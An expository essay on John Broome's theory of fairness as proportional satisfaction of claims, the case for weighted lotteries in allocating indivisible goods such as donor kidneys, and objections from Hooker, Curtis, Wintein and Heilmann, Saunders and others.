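# Broome's weighted-lottery account of fairness and the question of which reasons are claims

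## Scarce goods, lotteries and claims

A hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who will die without a transplant. The kidney is an indivisible good, meaning that it loses its value when divided, so at least one patient must go without. If the two are alike in everything that matters, most people think that tossing a coin is a fair way to choose between them, and fairer than having a doctor pick one. It is much harder to say why, and philosophers still argue over the answer given by the philosopher John Broome. On his account, some of the reasons for giving a person a good are claims, meaning duties owed to that person, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When the good can't be divided, a lottery partly meets that requirement. If some claims are stronger than others, Broome thinks the people with stronger claims should get better chances, which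 makes it a weighted lottery.

Broome's account has been applied beyond moral philosophy. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024), for instance, draws on it to argue that decisions made with the help of algorithms need an element of chance to respect people's claims to scarce resources. Applying the account this way requires knowing which reasons are claims, and Broome grants that this is not always clear.

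### Why a lottery is puzzling

Suppose now that the two patients, Ruth and Tom, differ. Ruth is younger and would probably get more years of life out of the kidney. Tom has waited longer and has two small children. Every reason in favour of one is in effect a reason against the other. We ordinarily settle such questions by weighing the reasons, so an expert could judge which patient has the better case and give that patient the kidney. A lottery seems to waste the expert's judgment, and nobody would choose the dose of a drug that way. If the reasons favour Ruth, a coin toss has an even chance of sending the kidney to the wrong patient.

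One reply is that we may have no reason to choose one recipient over another. In *Taming Chance*, a set of lectures on the use of chance in private and public decisions, Elster (1987) observed that most people regard deciding by lot as a curiosity. His own starting point was that we might as well pick at random when we have no such reason, and one of his examples was hospital administrators allocating kidneys. He suspected that people are reluctant to admit how often they are in this position, and that they prefer "the rituals of reason" to an honest toss. He also saw a practical advantage in lotteries, since people have little incentive to waste effort manoeuvring for a good when nobody knows in advance who will get it.

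This argument has considerable merit, since an expert who claims to have found Ruth's extra years slightly weightier than Tom's children, or the reverse, may well be performing a ritual. But it does not explain why the toss is *fair*. If the reasons balance exactly, weighing them gives the expert no ground for preferring a toss to any other way of picking, and she might as well take the file on top of the pile. Yet people think the toss is better than that. A hospital with an incorruptible expert whom nobody could lobby would not need a lottery to prevent manoeuvring, but a toss between two equal patients would seem just as fair there.

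Impartiality does not separate the toss from the weighing either, since an expert who applies the hospital's criteria without favour is as impartial as a coin. The philosopher Brad Hooker calls the impartial application of rules "formal fairness", and points out that even a bad rule can be applied impartially, such as a business club's rule against admitting Jews.

The toss does give each patient a chance, which depends on how the selection is made rather than how the result looks. In an example of Elster's, twenty pupils want a good that only ten can have, and someone matches their names, in alphabetical order, with a patternless string of ten 0s and ten 1s. The pupils may still suspect favouritism, since somebody could have picked that string to suit a friend. If an unbiased machine instead happens to produce 0 and 1 in strict alternation, they have no grounds for complaint once they are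 satisfied about the machine. Elster notes that lotteries usually give equal chances, though there are exceptions. In Georgia's land lottery of 1832, citizens had one chance each, but orphans, Revolutionary War veterans, heads of families and some others had two.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Economists ran into the same difficulty in a form that allows a short proof. Under expected utility theory the value of a risky prospect is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used this theory to derive utilitarianism, the view that the value of a state of affairs is the sum of the wellbeing of the people in it. His derivation, as Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, sets it out, had three assumptions:

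1. Each individual's choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The welfare of society increases with the expected utilities of its members.
3. Society's choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory as well.

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a very short comment on Harsanyi's paper, rejected assumption 3. The kidney shows what is wrong with it. Let the patients be equal again, so that giving the kidney to Ruth has some social value *w*, and giving it to Tom has the same value *w*. The value of tossing a fair coin is then

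½*w* + ½*w* = *w*.

If Ruth's chance of getting the kidney is *p* and Tom's is 1 − *p*, the value of the lottery is *pw* + (1 − *p*)*w*, which equals *w* for any *p*. A fair toss, a rigged draw that leaves Tom one chance in a hundred, and simply giving Ruth the kidney therefore come out equally good. Diamond held that this conflicts with what people feel about justice. The toss gives each patient half a chance of living, while giving Ruth the kidney outright leaves Tom with no chance.

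Within expected utility theory, no degree of risk aversion makes the toss better than the gift in Diamond's case. The theory does not require anyone to be indifferent to risk, as Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*, a later guide for philosophers. A person's utility can be a curved function of her wellbeing, so that an hour of something good for certain is worth more than an even gamble on two hours or none. But the curve only changes the utility assigned to each outcome. In Diamond's case the two outcomes have equal utility whatever the curve, so the toss has the same expected utility as the gift.

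Harsanyi's defenders have a better reply, which is to redescribe the outcomes. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, proposed a definition of a social state that includes the fairness of the procedure behind it. "Tom loses a toss and dies" is then a different state from "the hospital passes Tom over and he dies", and the two may differ in value without violating the axioms. Karni showed that a welfare function of Harsanyi's type, built on such states, is immune to Diamond's criticism. The repair is formally sound, but it relies on whatever notion of procedural fairness the members of the society already hold, so it does not explain why a toss should be fairer than a gift. Piller takes Broome's theory to provide that explanation.

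### Three kinds of reason

Broome thinks the expert's method wrongly assumes that all the reasons in her files can be weighed. He divides the reasons for giving a person a good into three kinds, which differ in how they enter a decision.

Some reasons concern the general good, the benefit an allocation produces regardless of what anyone is owed. Suppose Ruth runs a laboratory that is close to a treatment for malaria. The benefit to many people if she lives is a reason to give her the kidney, but it doesn't mean the kidney is owed to *her*. Reasons of this kind add up, and the larger total outweighs the smaller. If treating Tom would produce a still greater benefit, the laboratory's benefit has been weighed and nothing more is needed to take account of it.

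A side constraint determines what must be done, without any weighing. Suppose Tom's sister donated the kidney only for Tom, and this gives him a strict right to it. Then the hospital must not give it to Ruth, and the expert should not calculate how many malaria patients might benefit if it did.

The remaining reasons are claims. In *Fairness* (1991), Broome defines claims as reasons that are "duties owed to the candidate herself" (quoted by Piller from page 115 of the 1999 reprint). Suppose Ruth and Tom are both in the care of a public health service whose duty is to treat the people who depend on it. The service then owes treatment to each of them. The ground of a claim is the fact that gives rise to it. Here the ground is need, but Broome also mentions rights and debts of gratitude, and he allows that a claim may result from several such facts together. Piller gives the examples of children's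 claim to their parents' attention and students' claim to proper teaching.

A claim cannot work as a side constraint does, because Ruth and Tom both have a claim to the only kidney. Broome objects to the obvious alternative, weighing the two claims and satisfying the heavier, because it would "not seem to give proper recognition to the people's separateness" (p. 116 of the reprint).

Suppose, artificially, that Tom's claim has a strength of 5 and Ruth's a strength of 4. An expert who weighs them gives the kidney to Tom. If Ruth's claim were reduced to 1, or removed altogether, she would still get nothing, and she would have had no less chance of getting the kidney, because she never had any. The expert considered her claim, but it had no effect on what happened to her or on what might have happened. This would be acceptable if only the general good mattered, because the aim then is to produce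 as much benefit as possible, whoever receives it. But the health service owed something to Ruth in particular, and it does not meet that obligation by giving the kidney to Tom, just as a man who owes money to two people does not settle the smaller debt by repaying the larger.

The hospital could reply that it owed Ruth only serious and impartial consideration, which she received. Broome himself says only that weighing does not "seem" to give recognition, and the example will not persuade anyone who is content with the hospital's reply. Piller thinks the point needs no separate defence. On his reading, the core of the theory is the principle that equal claims call for equal treatment, and the refusal to add claims together follows from it. If one person's claim stands against the equal claims of two others, satisfying the two still leaves the one with less than they have, however many people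 are added to the other side. This seems logically right, but it means that the refusal to add claims depends entirely on the principle. Broome's main argument for the principle, as Piller reports it, is that it explains the value of lotteries better than any rival theory he knows. Someone who has never felt that the toss is fairer than the gift therefore has, so far, little reason to accept the principle or what follows from it.

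There is also a dispute about whether the three kinds of reason are distinct. According to Piller, Hooker assigns harms and benefits to one region of morality and prohibitions on acts like killing and torture to another, and doubts that need, desert, agreement and the rest form a well-defined region of their own for a theory of fairness to cover. Piller replies that it is a mistake to look for such a region, because one fact can bear on a decision in two ways. Meeting a need is usually a benefit, so Ruth's need for the kidney is relevant to the general good and is also the ground of her claim. If he is right, Broome's division sorts the ways in which facts count, and finding the same fact under two headings is no objection to it. Side constraints are more awkward. Piller reads Broome's wider moral theory as a form of consequentialism, with fairness as one good among others, and holds that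 rights understood as side constraints do not fit into it.

### Satisfaction and proportional satisfaction

In place of weighing, Broome proposes two requirements for claims: "they should be satisfied, and they should be satisfied proportionally" (p. 118 of the reprint). The first means that each claim ought to be met, other things being equal. Broome does not count this as part of fairness, which he takes to consist wholly in proportional satisfaction.

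A divisible good shows the difference best. Two farmers have claims to the water in a reservoir, and the second farmer's claim is twice as strong as the first's. Write *s* for the strength of a claim and *x* for the amount of water its holder receives. Proportional satisfaction then requires that

*x*₁ / *s*₁ = *x*₂ / *s*₂.

If the farmers' claims have strengths of 1 and 2, giving them 10 and 20 units of water meets the requirement. So does giving them 5 and 10 and leaving half the water in the reservoir, or giving them none. Broome openly accepts this. Fairness in his sense is comparative, meaning it depends on how people fare relative to one another. For people with equal claims, it is perfect whenever they all receive the same quantity, even if that quantity is zero. Leaving both farmers without water when there is water for both is plainly objectionable, because two claims go unmet and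 a benefit is wasted. These are failings under the satisfaction requirement and the general good.

Piller argues that much of the confusion about Broome's theory comes from running these requirements together. They differ over weighing, for example, because the satisfaction requirement favours meeting more claims rather than fewer, while the number met doesn't matter under proportional satisfaction. If a doctor can treat either one patient or two others, all with equally strong claims, either choice gives someone less than another person with an equal claim. Only treating nobody would be perfectly fair. She should still treat someone, because the benefit of doing so overrides fairness here, and Broome never meant fairness to be the whole of morality.

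In the kidney case, Ruth and Tom have equal claims. If the hospital throws the kidney away, it treats them with perfect fairness, but both die. If it gives the kidney to Ruth, it satisfies her claim and does nothing for Tom's, which is just as strong. If it tosses a coin, still only one of them gets the kidney, but each has had the same chance of it. Broome therefore ranks the toss as fairer than giving the kidney to Ruth but less fair than throwing it away. The hospital ought to hold a lottery only if the benefit of using the kidney outweighs the unfairness of the toss, and the unfairness of simply giving it to Ruth outweighs any extra good that would do. The second condition is easily met when the patients are alike, because giving the kidney to Ruth does no more good than the toss.

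Fairness can sometimes outweigh the benefit of giving someone the good. Piller imagines two children who disagree about how the family should spend Sunday afternoon. Their parent offers to settle it by lot, but they refuse, because each would rather have no outing than see the other win. Similarly, two rival states might prefer that a prestigious project go to neither of them rather than to one of them by lot. On Broome's theory they have a point, since any lottery ends in unequal satisfaction of equal claims and so involves some loss of fairness. The children may be moved less by fairness than by jealousy, and the example does not flatter the theory. But it illustrates the theory's implication that whether a lottery is worth the loss of fairness depends on what is at stake, so that a lottery may be justified to save a life but not to choose an outing.

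Fairness can also be outweighed by the number of people who could be saved. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) discussed the choice between saving five people and saving one. Frances Kamm had described three procedures for choosing, all of which she considered fair. Broome rejected all three and argued that the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, giving the one person the same chance as the five. But he also argued that you should save the five without tossing a coin, because the greater good of doing so overrides fairness. A critic who objects that lotteries would lead to more deaths has therefore not yet disagreed with Broome, who accepts that point in this case. This concession makes his theory harder to test. Whenever the theory implies that some strange procedure would be the fair one, a defender can agree that the procedure would be wrong and say that fairness is outweighed. That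 reply is hard to assess without some independent idea of how much fairness weighs.

### Where Broome set the account out

Broome developed these ideas over about fifteen years. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) asked when, if ever, fairness requires random selection, and argued that a utilitarian approach to the question is inadequate. His list of publications (Broome 2023) includes a companion article from the same year, "Uncertainty and fairness", in the *Economic Journal*, and a 1988 chapter on fairness and quality-adjusted life years, which measure health benefit by both length and quality of life. His book *Weighing Goods* (1991) deals with the value of equality and the foundations of decision theory, the subjects of Diamond and Harsanyi's earlier debate. *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome 1994) turned to medical rationing, with Oregon's plan for rationing health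 care and its treatment of disabilities as the example. His reply to Kamm followed in 1998.

The main statement of the theory is Broome's short paper *Fairness*, in volume 91 of the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*. The volume is for 1990–91 and the issue is dated June 1991, so writers cite the paper under both years. It runs from page 87 to page 101, or to page 102 in some records. Broome reprinted it in his 1999 collection *Ethics out of Economics*, on pages 111 to 122.

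## The argument for a weighted lottery

Broome's reasoning from fairness to unequal chances has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Fairness is wholly comparative.
2. Fairness requires proportional satisfaction, so a person with a stronger claim should get more of the good.
3. Nobody can share out an indivisible good in proportion to claims.
4. Withholding the good from everyone would be perfectly fair, but it would waste the good, and sometimes the waste is worse than a measure of unfairness.
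5. Giving a person a chance of the good goes some way towards treating her claim fairly.
6. So, if someone is going to get the good, each person's chance of it should be in proportion to the strength of her claim.

Premise 3 is true by definition, and the fairness of withholding follows from premises 1 and 2. Critics of premise 5 think that a chance of a kidney does nothing to meet a claim to one. The weights come from premise 2, but someone could agree that equal claims call for equal chances and still think that, when claims differ, the person with the strongest claim should simply get the good.

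### Why proportion?

The main support for premise 2 is Broome's argument that it explains the value of lotteries better than rival theories do. Hooker, in a 2005 paper also called *Fairness*, accepts that this would make Broome's theory the better one if it were at least as plausible as its rivals in other respects, but he doubts whether it has these advantages.

One of Broome's examples is a coin toss to decide who starts a game in the better position. The toss seems fair even if one player is more popular and her victory would please more people. Hooker finds this unpersuasive. In professional basketball, the team with the best record over the season gets home-court advantage in the playoffs, and a tennis tournament gives the best-ranked player the easiest draw. Neither practice seems less fair than a toss. He is right about games, where earlier performance is a sensible basis for an advantage,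 but his objection does not apply to the kidney case, because Ruth and Tom have no earlier performance to compare.

A more serious difficulty is that a toss between equal claims can only be evidence about equal claims. Piller, who defends Broome, admits that the step to unequal claims is not conclusive. He mentions the rival principle that we should treat equal claims equally but satisfy the stronger claim when claims are unequal. This principle explains the toss between Ruth and Tom just as well as Broome's does.

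Cases involving divisible goods help us choose between the two principles. Suppose two people make something together and sell it, one having worked six hours and the other five. The rival principle gives all the money to the first. Piller thinks this is unfair, and it is hard to disagree. But someone could divide money in proportion to claims and still think that a kidney should go to whoever has the strongest claim, so Broome needs a further argument about indivisible goods.

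### The formula

Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, states Broome's account in symbols. If *n* people have claims to a single indivisible good, and person *i*'s claim has strength *s*ᵢ, her chance of winning should be

*p*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ).

In a weighted lottery, each person's chance is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of all the claims. In Sharadin's example, Ann's claim to a donor heart is twice as strong as Bryant's, so Ann's chance is 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds, and Bryant's is one-third.

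Sharadin uses the same fraction for divisible goods, where it fixes a person's share. A claimant's chance of the heart equals the part of it she would receive if hearts could be divided like grain. The formula also meets the condition for the two farmers and their reservoir, with chances in place of water, since *p*₁/*s*₁ = *p*₂/*s*₂. Only the ratios between the strengths of claims matter, so strengths of 200 and 100 give the same odds as 2 and 1. If a third patient arrives with a claim of strength 1, Ann's chance falls to a half and Bryant's to a quarter, but hers is still twice his.

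Broome's own statement is looser than the formula, since he does "not mean 'proportion' to be taken too precisely" (p. 117 of the reprint). He does mean that equal claims require equal satisfaction, that stronger claims require more than weaker ones, and, "very importantly", that weaker claims require some. Many lotteries meet these conditions. For claims of 3 to 2, odds of 60 to 40, 55 to 45 and 80 to 20 all do. Broome describes chances in proportion to strength as the ideal (p. 120 of the reprint), so the formula is a target. A hospital that gave Bryant a 35 per cent chance instead of 40 would miss it slightly, but a hospital that gave him no chance would do what Broome most wants to rule out.

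### Claims that are nearly equal

Broome's most direct argument for giving weaker claims a chance appears in his 1984 paper, which Piller quotes. Two people need the same food, and only one can have it. If they are equally needy, giving each an even chance is fair. Now suppose one is very slightly less needy. Broome finds it implausible that giving this person no chance at all could suddenly be fair.

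Suppose two people have claims with strengths of 100 and 99. If the strongest claim always wins, the second person's chance falls from the 50 per cent he would have with an equal claim to zero, because his claim is 1 per cent weaker. The formula gives him a chance of 99/199, or about 49.75 per cent, so a small difference in what the two people are owed makes only a small difference to their chances.

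Piller has a similar intuition about a case in which two colleagues finish a job early and one of them can go home. If one has done slightly more of the work, he thinks a suitably weighted lottery is a good way to decide who leaves. Broome's second argument is that if lotteries were appropriate only when claims were exactly equal, then any difference between claims, however small, would matter more than the fairness a lottery brings, and fairness is too important for that. Piller thinks this is a good argument but admits that it will not persuade someone who thinks a lottery between unequal claims is unfair, because that person will deny that the lottery brings any fairness.

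Such an opponent can also say that small differences often have large effects and that nobody minds. Hooker points out that we hope the most deserving candidate gets the job, and do not want the job divided according to desert. The first company to patent a medicine takes the profits even if another was only a few months behind. He explains that prior agreements presumably settle when the winner should take everything. Patients have not agreed to compete for a kidney, so Broome's argument still applies to them, but the examples show that a sudden drop isn't absurd in itself. The argument depends on our finding the drop unfair in the particular case, as I think most readers will in the food case.

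The argument also does not establish the formula. It shows that a slightly weaker claim should get a nearly equal chance, but not how quickly chances should fall as claims become more unequal. Suppose a hospital set the chances in proportion to the squares of the claims' strengths. Claims of 100 and 99 would get about 50.5 and 49.5 per cent, which satisfies the near-equality intuition. Claims of 2 and 1 would get four-fifths and one-fifth, where the formula gives two-thirds and one-third. A rule that gave no chance to claims below some fraction of the strongest would also satisfy the intuition, provided the chances shrank gradually to nothing. Broome reads "proportion" loosely enough to allow the squares. But the food case does not support his view that weaker claims always require some satisfaction, and critics therefore challenge him on very unequal claims, such as one person's need to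 save her life against another's need to save a finger.

### When to hold a lottery

The formula sets the odds of a lottery but doesn't show that anyone should hold one. Broome's two conditions for holding one are that it is important to be fair and that "the candidates' claims are equal or roughly equal" (p. 120 of the reprint).

The first condition is there because other considerations can outweigh fairness, including what Broome calls "expediency" (p. 96 of the journal version, quoted in Tomlin 2012, *On Fairness and Claims*). A hospital with a queue of minor injuries need not draw lots to decide whom to see first if the draw would delay everyone.

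The second condition arises because a lottery can give the good to someone with a weaker claim. That result is more unfair than giving it to the person with the strongest claim, which is still somewhat unfair because it overrides the other claims. The lottery itself, however, treats everyone's claim with some fairness. When several claims are roughly but not exactly equal, Broome says that even a lottery with equal chances might be fairer than giving the good to the person with the strongest claim. That depends on "a complicated judgement" that weighs the fairness the lottery contributes against the likelihood of the less fair result.

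This condition makes the weights less important than they first appear. For claims of 10 and 9, the formula gives chances of about 53 and 47 per cent, so a hospital that tossed a coin would give nearly the same chances. The weights make a real difference for claims of 3 to 1, but those claims are not roughly equal. According to Piller, Broome considers only very small differences whenever he endorses weighted lotteries. For claims of 3 to 2, the weights still matter, and it takes judgement to decide whether the claims are close enough for a draw.

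### The debtor who burns the money

Premise 1 makes fairness wholly comparative, and Hooker offers a simple case against it. You have promised to pay Jack and Jill £50 each today, and you have some money to pay them with, but you burn it all. Since neither gets anything, you have treated them equally and therefore, on Broome's theory, fairly. Hooker makes the same point about a debtor who could pay both in full but pays each only half.

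Hooker concludes that Broome has described only comparative fairness. Absolute fairness means giving a person what you owe her, however you treat anyone else, and the debtor treats Jack and Jill unfairly in this sense. Hooker would amend the theory so that fairness requires "the greatest possible proportionate satisfaction of claims".

Ben Saunders agrees. He writes that if he has promised someone money and can pay it, "it is unfair of me either to keep it or burn it" (quoted in Wintein and Heilmann 2024, *How to be absolutely fair Part I*). Saunders (2009) applies the same thought to lotteries in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases*, where he says that a rescuer who could save one of two people would not be fair to them if she gave each only a 10 per cent chance. Such a lottery treats them equally but has an 80 per cent chance of saving nobody.

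Broome can still condemn the debtor for violating the satisfaction requirement. The disagreement is about whether the debtor has also been unfair.

Piller defends Broome with the example of a lecturer who marks essays by throwing dice. The students all have the same claim to proper marking, and the lecturer treats them all in the same way. They can still complain that he ignores the published criteria and shows no respect for their work. Now suppose he reads one student's essay properly and gives it a poor mark. This student can't complain that his essay wasn't marked properly, but he can complain that everyone else had the chance of a lucky throw. His complaint is purely comparative, and it makes sense only if we have a notion of fair treatment that doesn't depend on people getting what they are owed.

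Piller also tells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom the police beat during the student protests at Columbia University in 1968. Morgenbesser reportedly said that it was unjust to beat innocent protesters but not unfair, because everyone got beaten. Some people tell the story with the two words swapped, which weakens it as evidence about the word "fair". Piller accepts this, and allows that ordinary usage equally permits us to say that the lecturer treated all his students unfairly. He claims that we need a purely comparative concept, whatever we call it, and cites Aristotle's view of distributive justice as proportion in support.

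The dice example establishes that there are comparative complaints, but not that fairness consists only of them, and the burnt money suggests that it does not. The argument for a weighted lottery does not need the stronger claim. If fairness has a comparative part that requires proportional satisfaction, a hospital with one kidney still has a reason to set the patients' chances by the strength of their claims. Broome must give up the first half of premise 4, which implies that throwing the kidney away would be perfectly fair, but few people would want to keep that implication. Throwing the kidney away would not be perfectly fair, because it would leave both patients without something that one of them could have had.

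### Adding absolute fairness

In *To be fair*, Curtis (2014) argues that fairness requires an allocator to satisfy claims as far as possible while treating them equally. If there is enough of the good to satisfy every claim, she should do so. If there isn't, she should divide all of it in proportion to the claims. If the good comes in units that she cannot split, she should give each person the whole units in their share and hold a lottery for the rest.

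Suppose a farmer has eight horses but owes five to Ada and four to Ben. She can meet eight-ninths of what she owes, so Ada's share is 4⁴⁄₉ horses and Ben's is 3⁵⁄₉. Ada is certain to get four horses and Ben is certain to get three. Ada then has a four-ninths chance of getting the last horse, and Ben has a five-ninths chance. Ben has the better chance, although the farmer owes him less, because the first seven horses leave him further short of his share.

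Curtis's method also covers draws with several prizes, for which the simple formula is not enough. Let there be two horses and three people with claims to nine, eight and three. Their shares are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of a horse, and these become their chances of getting one. But the farmer has to give the horses to a pair of people, so she needs a probability for each pair. Write *x* for the first and second person, *y* for the first and third, and *z* for the second and third. Then

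*x* + *y* = 0.9, *x* + *z* = 0.8, *y* + *z* = 0.3,

and the solution is *x* = 0.7, *y* = 0.2 and *z* = 0.1. With more people there may be infinitely many solutions. Curtis regards them all as fair, since each person's overall chance is the same in every one.

Broome considers such a lottery second best, but Curtis thinks it is fully fair because it treats everyone equally and uses all of the good. The two theories can also imply different odds. In one of Curtis's cases, an allocator has 1,999 indivisible units but owes 2,000: 1,000 to one person and one each to a thousand others. Curtis gives the large creditor an even chance of bearing the loss, and otherwise one of the small creditors goes without. On his reading, Broome would make the large creditor bear it almost every time, because that result is closer to perfect proportion. Curtis objects that this gives part of the large creditor's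 claim less weight. But a creditor who receives 999 of 1,000 units surely has less to complain about than one who is owed a single unit and gets nothing, so Broome's answer seems better in this case.

Wintein and Heilmann object that Curtis treats a claim as only an amount, when it also has a strength. Suppose Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60. The amounts differ, but his reasons to repay them are equally strong. If Romeo has only 40, he should therefore pay each of them half of what he owes, 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio. Now suppose Anna has worked one day a week on a joint project and Beta three, and the project is worth 20. Each has a claim to part of the same 20, but Beta's claim is three times as strong, so Anna should get 5 and Beta 15.

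They call Abram's claim absolute, because Romeo owes him the full 20 whatever anyone else is owed. Anna's claim is notional, because her part of the 20 depends on a comparison with Beta. But Anna and Beta together have an absolute claim to the whole 20. Fairness then requires allocators to satisfy absolute claims as far as possible, without giving anyone more than they have a claim to, and to satisfy individual claims in proportion to their strength. When these two requirements conflict, the first takes priority.

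They conflict in the following case. Romeo again owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio, and this time he has 80. Abram's greater need makes his claim twice as strong. If Romeo pays both debts in full, he satisfies the two claims equally. To satisfy them in proportion to their strength, he would have to do something like pay Abram his 20 and Benvolio only 30, and keep the remaining 30. Wintein and Heilmann think this absurd and conclude that he should pay both in full.

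This case is harder for Broome than the burnt money, where his theory failed to find unfairness in a debtor who paid nobody, because it now implies that a debtor who pays everybody in full is unfair. He can say that the satisfaction requirement outweighs the unfairness, so Romeo should still pay in full. The imprecision of "proportion" does not help him, because he insists that stronger claims require more satisfaction than weaker ones, and full payment breaks even that rule. Wintein and Heilmann assume without argument that fairness has an absolute dimension, but their example is a good reason to think it does.

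When there is too little money to pay every debt, their rule works in rounds. If Romeo also owes 40 to a third creditor, Capulet, and has only 80, weighting each debt by the strength of the claim gives about 22.9 to Abram, 34.3 to Benvolio and 22.9 to Capulet. Abram would get more than the 20 he is owed, so Romeo pays him 20 and divides the remaining 60 between the others in proportion to their weighted debts, giving 36 to Benvolio and 24 to Capulet.

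Wintein and Heilmann restrict this theory to divisible goods, but lotteries raise the same problem. Suppose a hospital has two kidneys for three patients, whose claims have strengths of 4, 1 and 1. To use both kidneys and keep the chances strictly proportional to the claims, the hospital would have to give the first patient a chance of four-thirds, which is impossible. It could keep the proportions by giving the first patient a kidney for certain and the others a one-in-four chance each, but then the second kidney would go unused half the time. Working in rounds, it would give the first patient a kidney and toss a coin between the other two, which is plainly what it should do.

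### One person or five

In all these cases the weights depend on the strength of each person's claim. Philosophers also use the term "weighted lottery" for a draw in which the weights depend on the size of each group. The usual example comes from John Taurek, who imagined in 1977 that a rescuer can save either five people or one other person, David. Each of the six will die unless rescued, and their claims are equally strong. Taurek thought it fair to toss a coin. Under Frances Kamm's procedure of proportional chances, the five have a five-sixths chance of being saved and David has a one-sixth chance.

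The two kinds of weighting can give opposite results. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person with a claim of strength 2 or two people with claims of strength 1 each. If chances are proportional to the strength of each person's claim, the single person should have twice the chance of each of the others, so two-thirds against one-third. If chances are proportional to the number of people in each group, the pair has two-thirds and the single person one-third.

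Broome's formula assumes that only one person can have the good, so Kamm's procedure does not follow from it, even though six equal claims seem to call for six equal tickets. Under Kamm's procedure, a win for any of the five saves them all, so each of them has a five-sixths chance and David has one-sixth, although their claims are equal. A coin toss gives all six a one-half chance, the highest equal chance possible. This fits Broome's verdict, in his reply to Kamm, that only the coin is fair. On his view, the numbers give the rescuer a reason to override fairness but do not change which odds are fair.

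The case for letting numbers affect the odds begins with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's objection to tossing a coin, as Saunders presents it. A rescuer is about to toss a coin between A and B when she notices C beside B. If she tosses the coin anyway, she decides as though C were not there. Scanlon concludes that she should save the larger group. Saunders replies that a person's presence can also make no difference under Scanlon's rule. If three people are on one side and one on the other, and a second person joins the smaller side, the rescuer still saves the three. If each side's chance is proportional to its size, every arrival changes the odds. They are 50–50 with one person on each side, 67–33 with two against one, and 75–25 with three against one. When a second person joins the smaller side, they become 60–40.

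Hirose (2007), in *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases*, criticises this procedure, and Saunders turns his objections into a dilemma. Suppose again that the rescuer can save either A or both B and C, and that each person starts with a one-third chance. If B and C may not combine their chances, there is a one-third chance that she saves nobody, and the obvious way to avoid this is to go back to tossing a coin. If they may combine them, the rescuer could just as well draw the name of someone *not* to save. Two times in three she would draw B or C and leave both behind, so A would have the better chance of being saved.

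Saunders's answer is to draw the names of people not to save one at a time, stopping once the rescuer can save everyone who is left. If A's name comes out first, the rescuer can save B and C. If B's comes out first, she draws again between A and C, and if C's comes out first, between A and B. A then has a one-third chance of being saved, B and C have a one-third chance of being saved together, and each has a one-sixth chance of being saved alone. But if the rescuer is going to save B or C anyway, it would be pointless to leave the other behind because of an earlier draw. Saving both doesn't reduce A's chance, and it raises the pair's chance to two-thirds, as in Kamm's procedure. For groups of any size, each group's chance is proportional to its size, because the rescuer saves the group containing the name that would come out last, and every name is equally likely to be last.

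This ingeniously derives proportional chances from individual draws, but A can still object. Saunders says that improving the others' chances does not harm A. That is true if A would otherwise have had a one-third chance, but a coin toss would have given each of A, B and C a one-half chance. Saunders also holds that fairness calls for equal and maximal concern, which is why he rejected giving two people a 10 per cent chance each. This principle seems to favour the coin over a draw that starts everyone at one-third. Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, also argues that lotteries weighted by numbers fail to treat each person with equal moral respect.

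Sometimes there is a reason to save the larger group that doesn't require overriding fairness. Saunders finds it in Scanlon's remark that a lottery would "reshuffle the moral deck". Suppose five people are on a ship that breaks up in a storm, and chance alone determines which four reach a lifeboat and which one is left in the water. Beforehand, each has an 80 per cent chance of being among the four, and so of surviving if rescuers always save the larger group. A lottery weighted by numbers would reduce each person's chance of survival to 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a coin toss would reduce it to 50 per cent. All five would therefore prefer the rule of saving the larger group. But if David is a fisherman who always goes out alone, and the other four always sail together, he never had a chance of being in the larger group, so under that rule he has no chance of being rescued.

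## Whether a chance counts as fair treatment

Suppose Bryant, who had a one-third chance of the donor heart, loses the draw to Ann. Broome's argument for weighted lotteries depends on the premise that this chance still counts toward treating Bryant's claim fairly. Broome calls its contribution "surrogate satisfaction", which can mean two things. The chance may be a substitute for the heart, worth less but still worth something to Bryant. Or giving people chances may be one way of treating them, and in this respect the hospital can treat Ann and Bryant in proportion to their claims even though only one gets the heart.

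### The fair-share view

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager developed the idea of a chance as a substitute in *Just Lotteries* (1988). If *P* people are equally entitled to *G* units of a good, a lottery gives each person a *G*/*P* chance of getting one unit. With two kidneys and five patients, each has a two-fifths chance. Kornhauser and Sager call this "a probabilistic division of the good ex ante", meaning before the draw (quoted by Piller). They think a lottery is just because it divides the good equally among people with equal entitlements. Piller calls this the fair-share view. On this view, giving two people each a half chance of a kidney is an extension of ordinary sharing, such as giving each of them half a cake.

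Piller calls giving two patients each half a chance of a kidney "a division of the good in name only", because the kidney stays whole and one patient will get all of it while the other gets nothing. This differs from dividing a cake, where none is left once two people have each taken half.

Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, doubts that morality ever requires a lottery between equal claims and argues that a chance is not even a substitute benefit. Defenders of lotteries need to show that a chance is worth something to a person whose claim is to the kidney itself. They can't assume that each patient has a claim to a chance, which a lottery would satisfy in full, because they are trying to explain why we owe people a chance.

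People prefer a chance to no chance, and Henning agrees that this is rational, but he denies that it makes the chance a benefit. Suppose a host has one can of food for several hungry people. If the host gives everybody a can opener before deciding who gets the can, everybody should want an opener. But they have no reason to prefer this to a procedure in which one person gets the can and an opener together. It would be "a mean joke" to tell the losers that at least they each got an opener.

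In another of his cases, you and a stranger both need rescuing. The rescuer will either toss a coin or save the person whose name is already written on a piece of paper. If you think the paper is equally likely to name either of you, your prospect of survival is 50 per cent either way, and it would be odd to pay for the toss. Now suppose you think the paper is 51 per cent likely to name you. If you care only about surviving, you should hope the rescuer uses the paper. But if a chance were valuable in itself, its value might outweigh the extra percentage point, and you might rationally prefer the toss. Henning thinks this is absurd, because it counts the chance twice, first as a prospect of survival and then as a further good.

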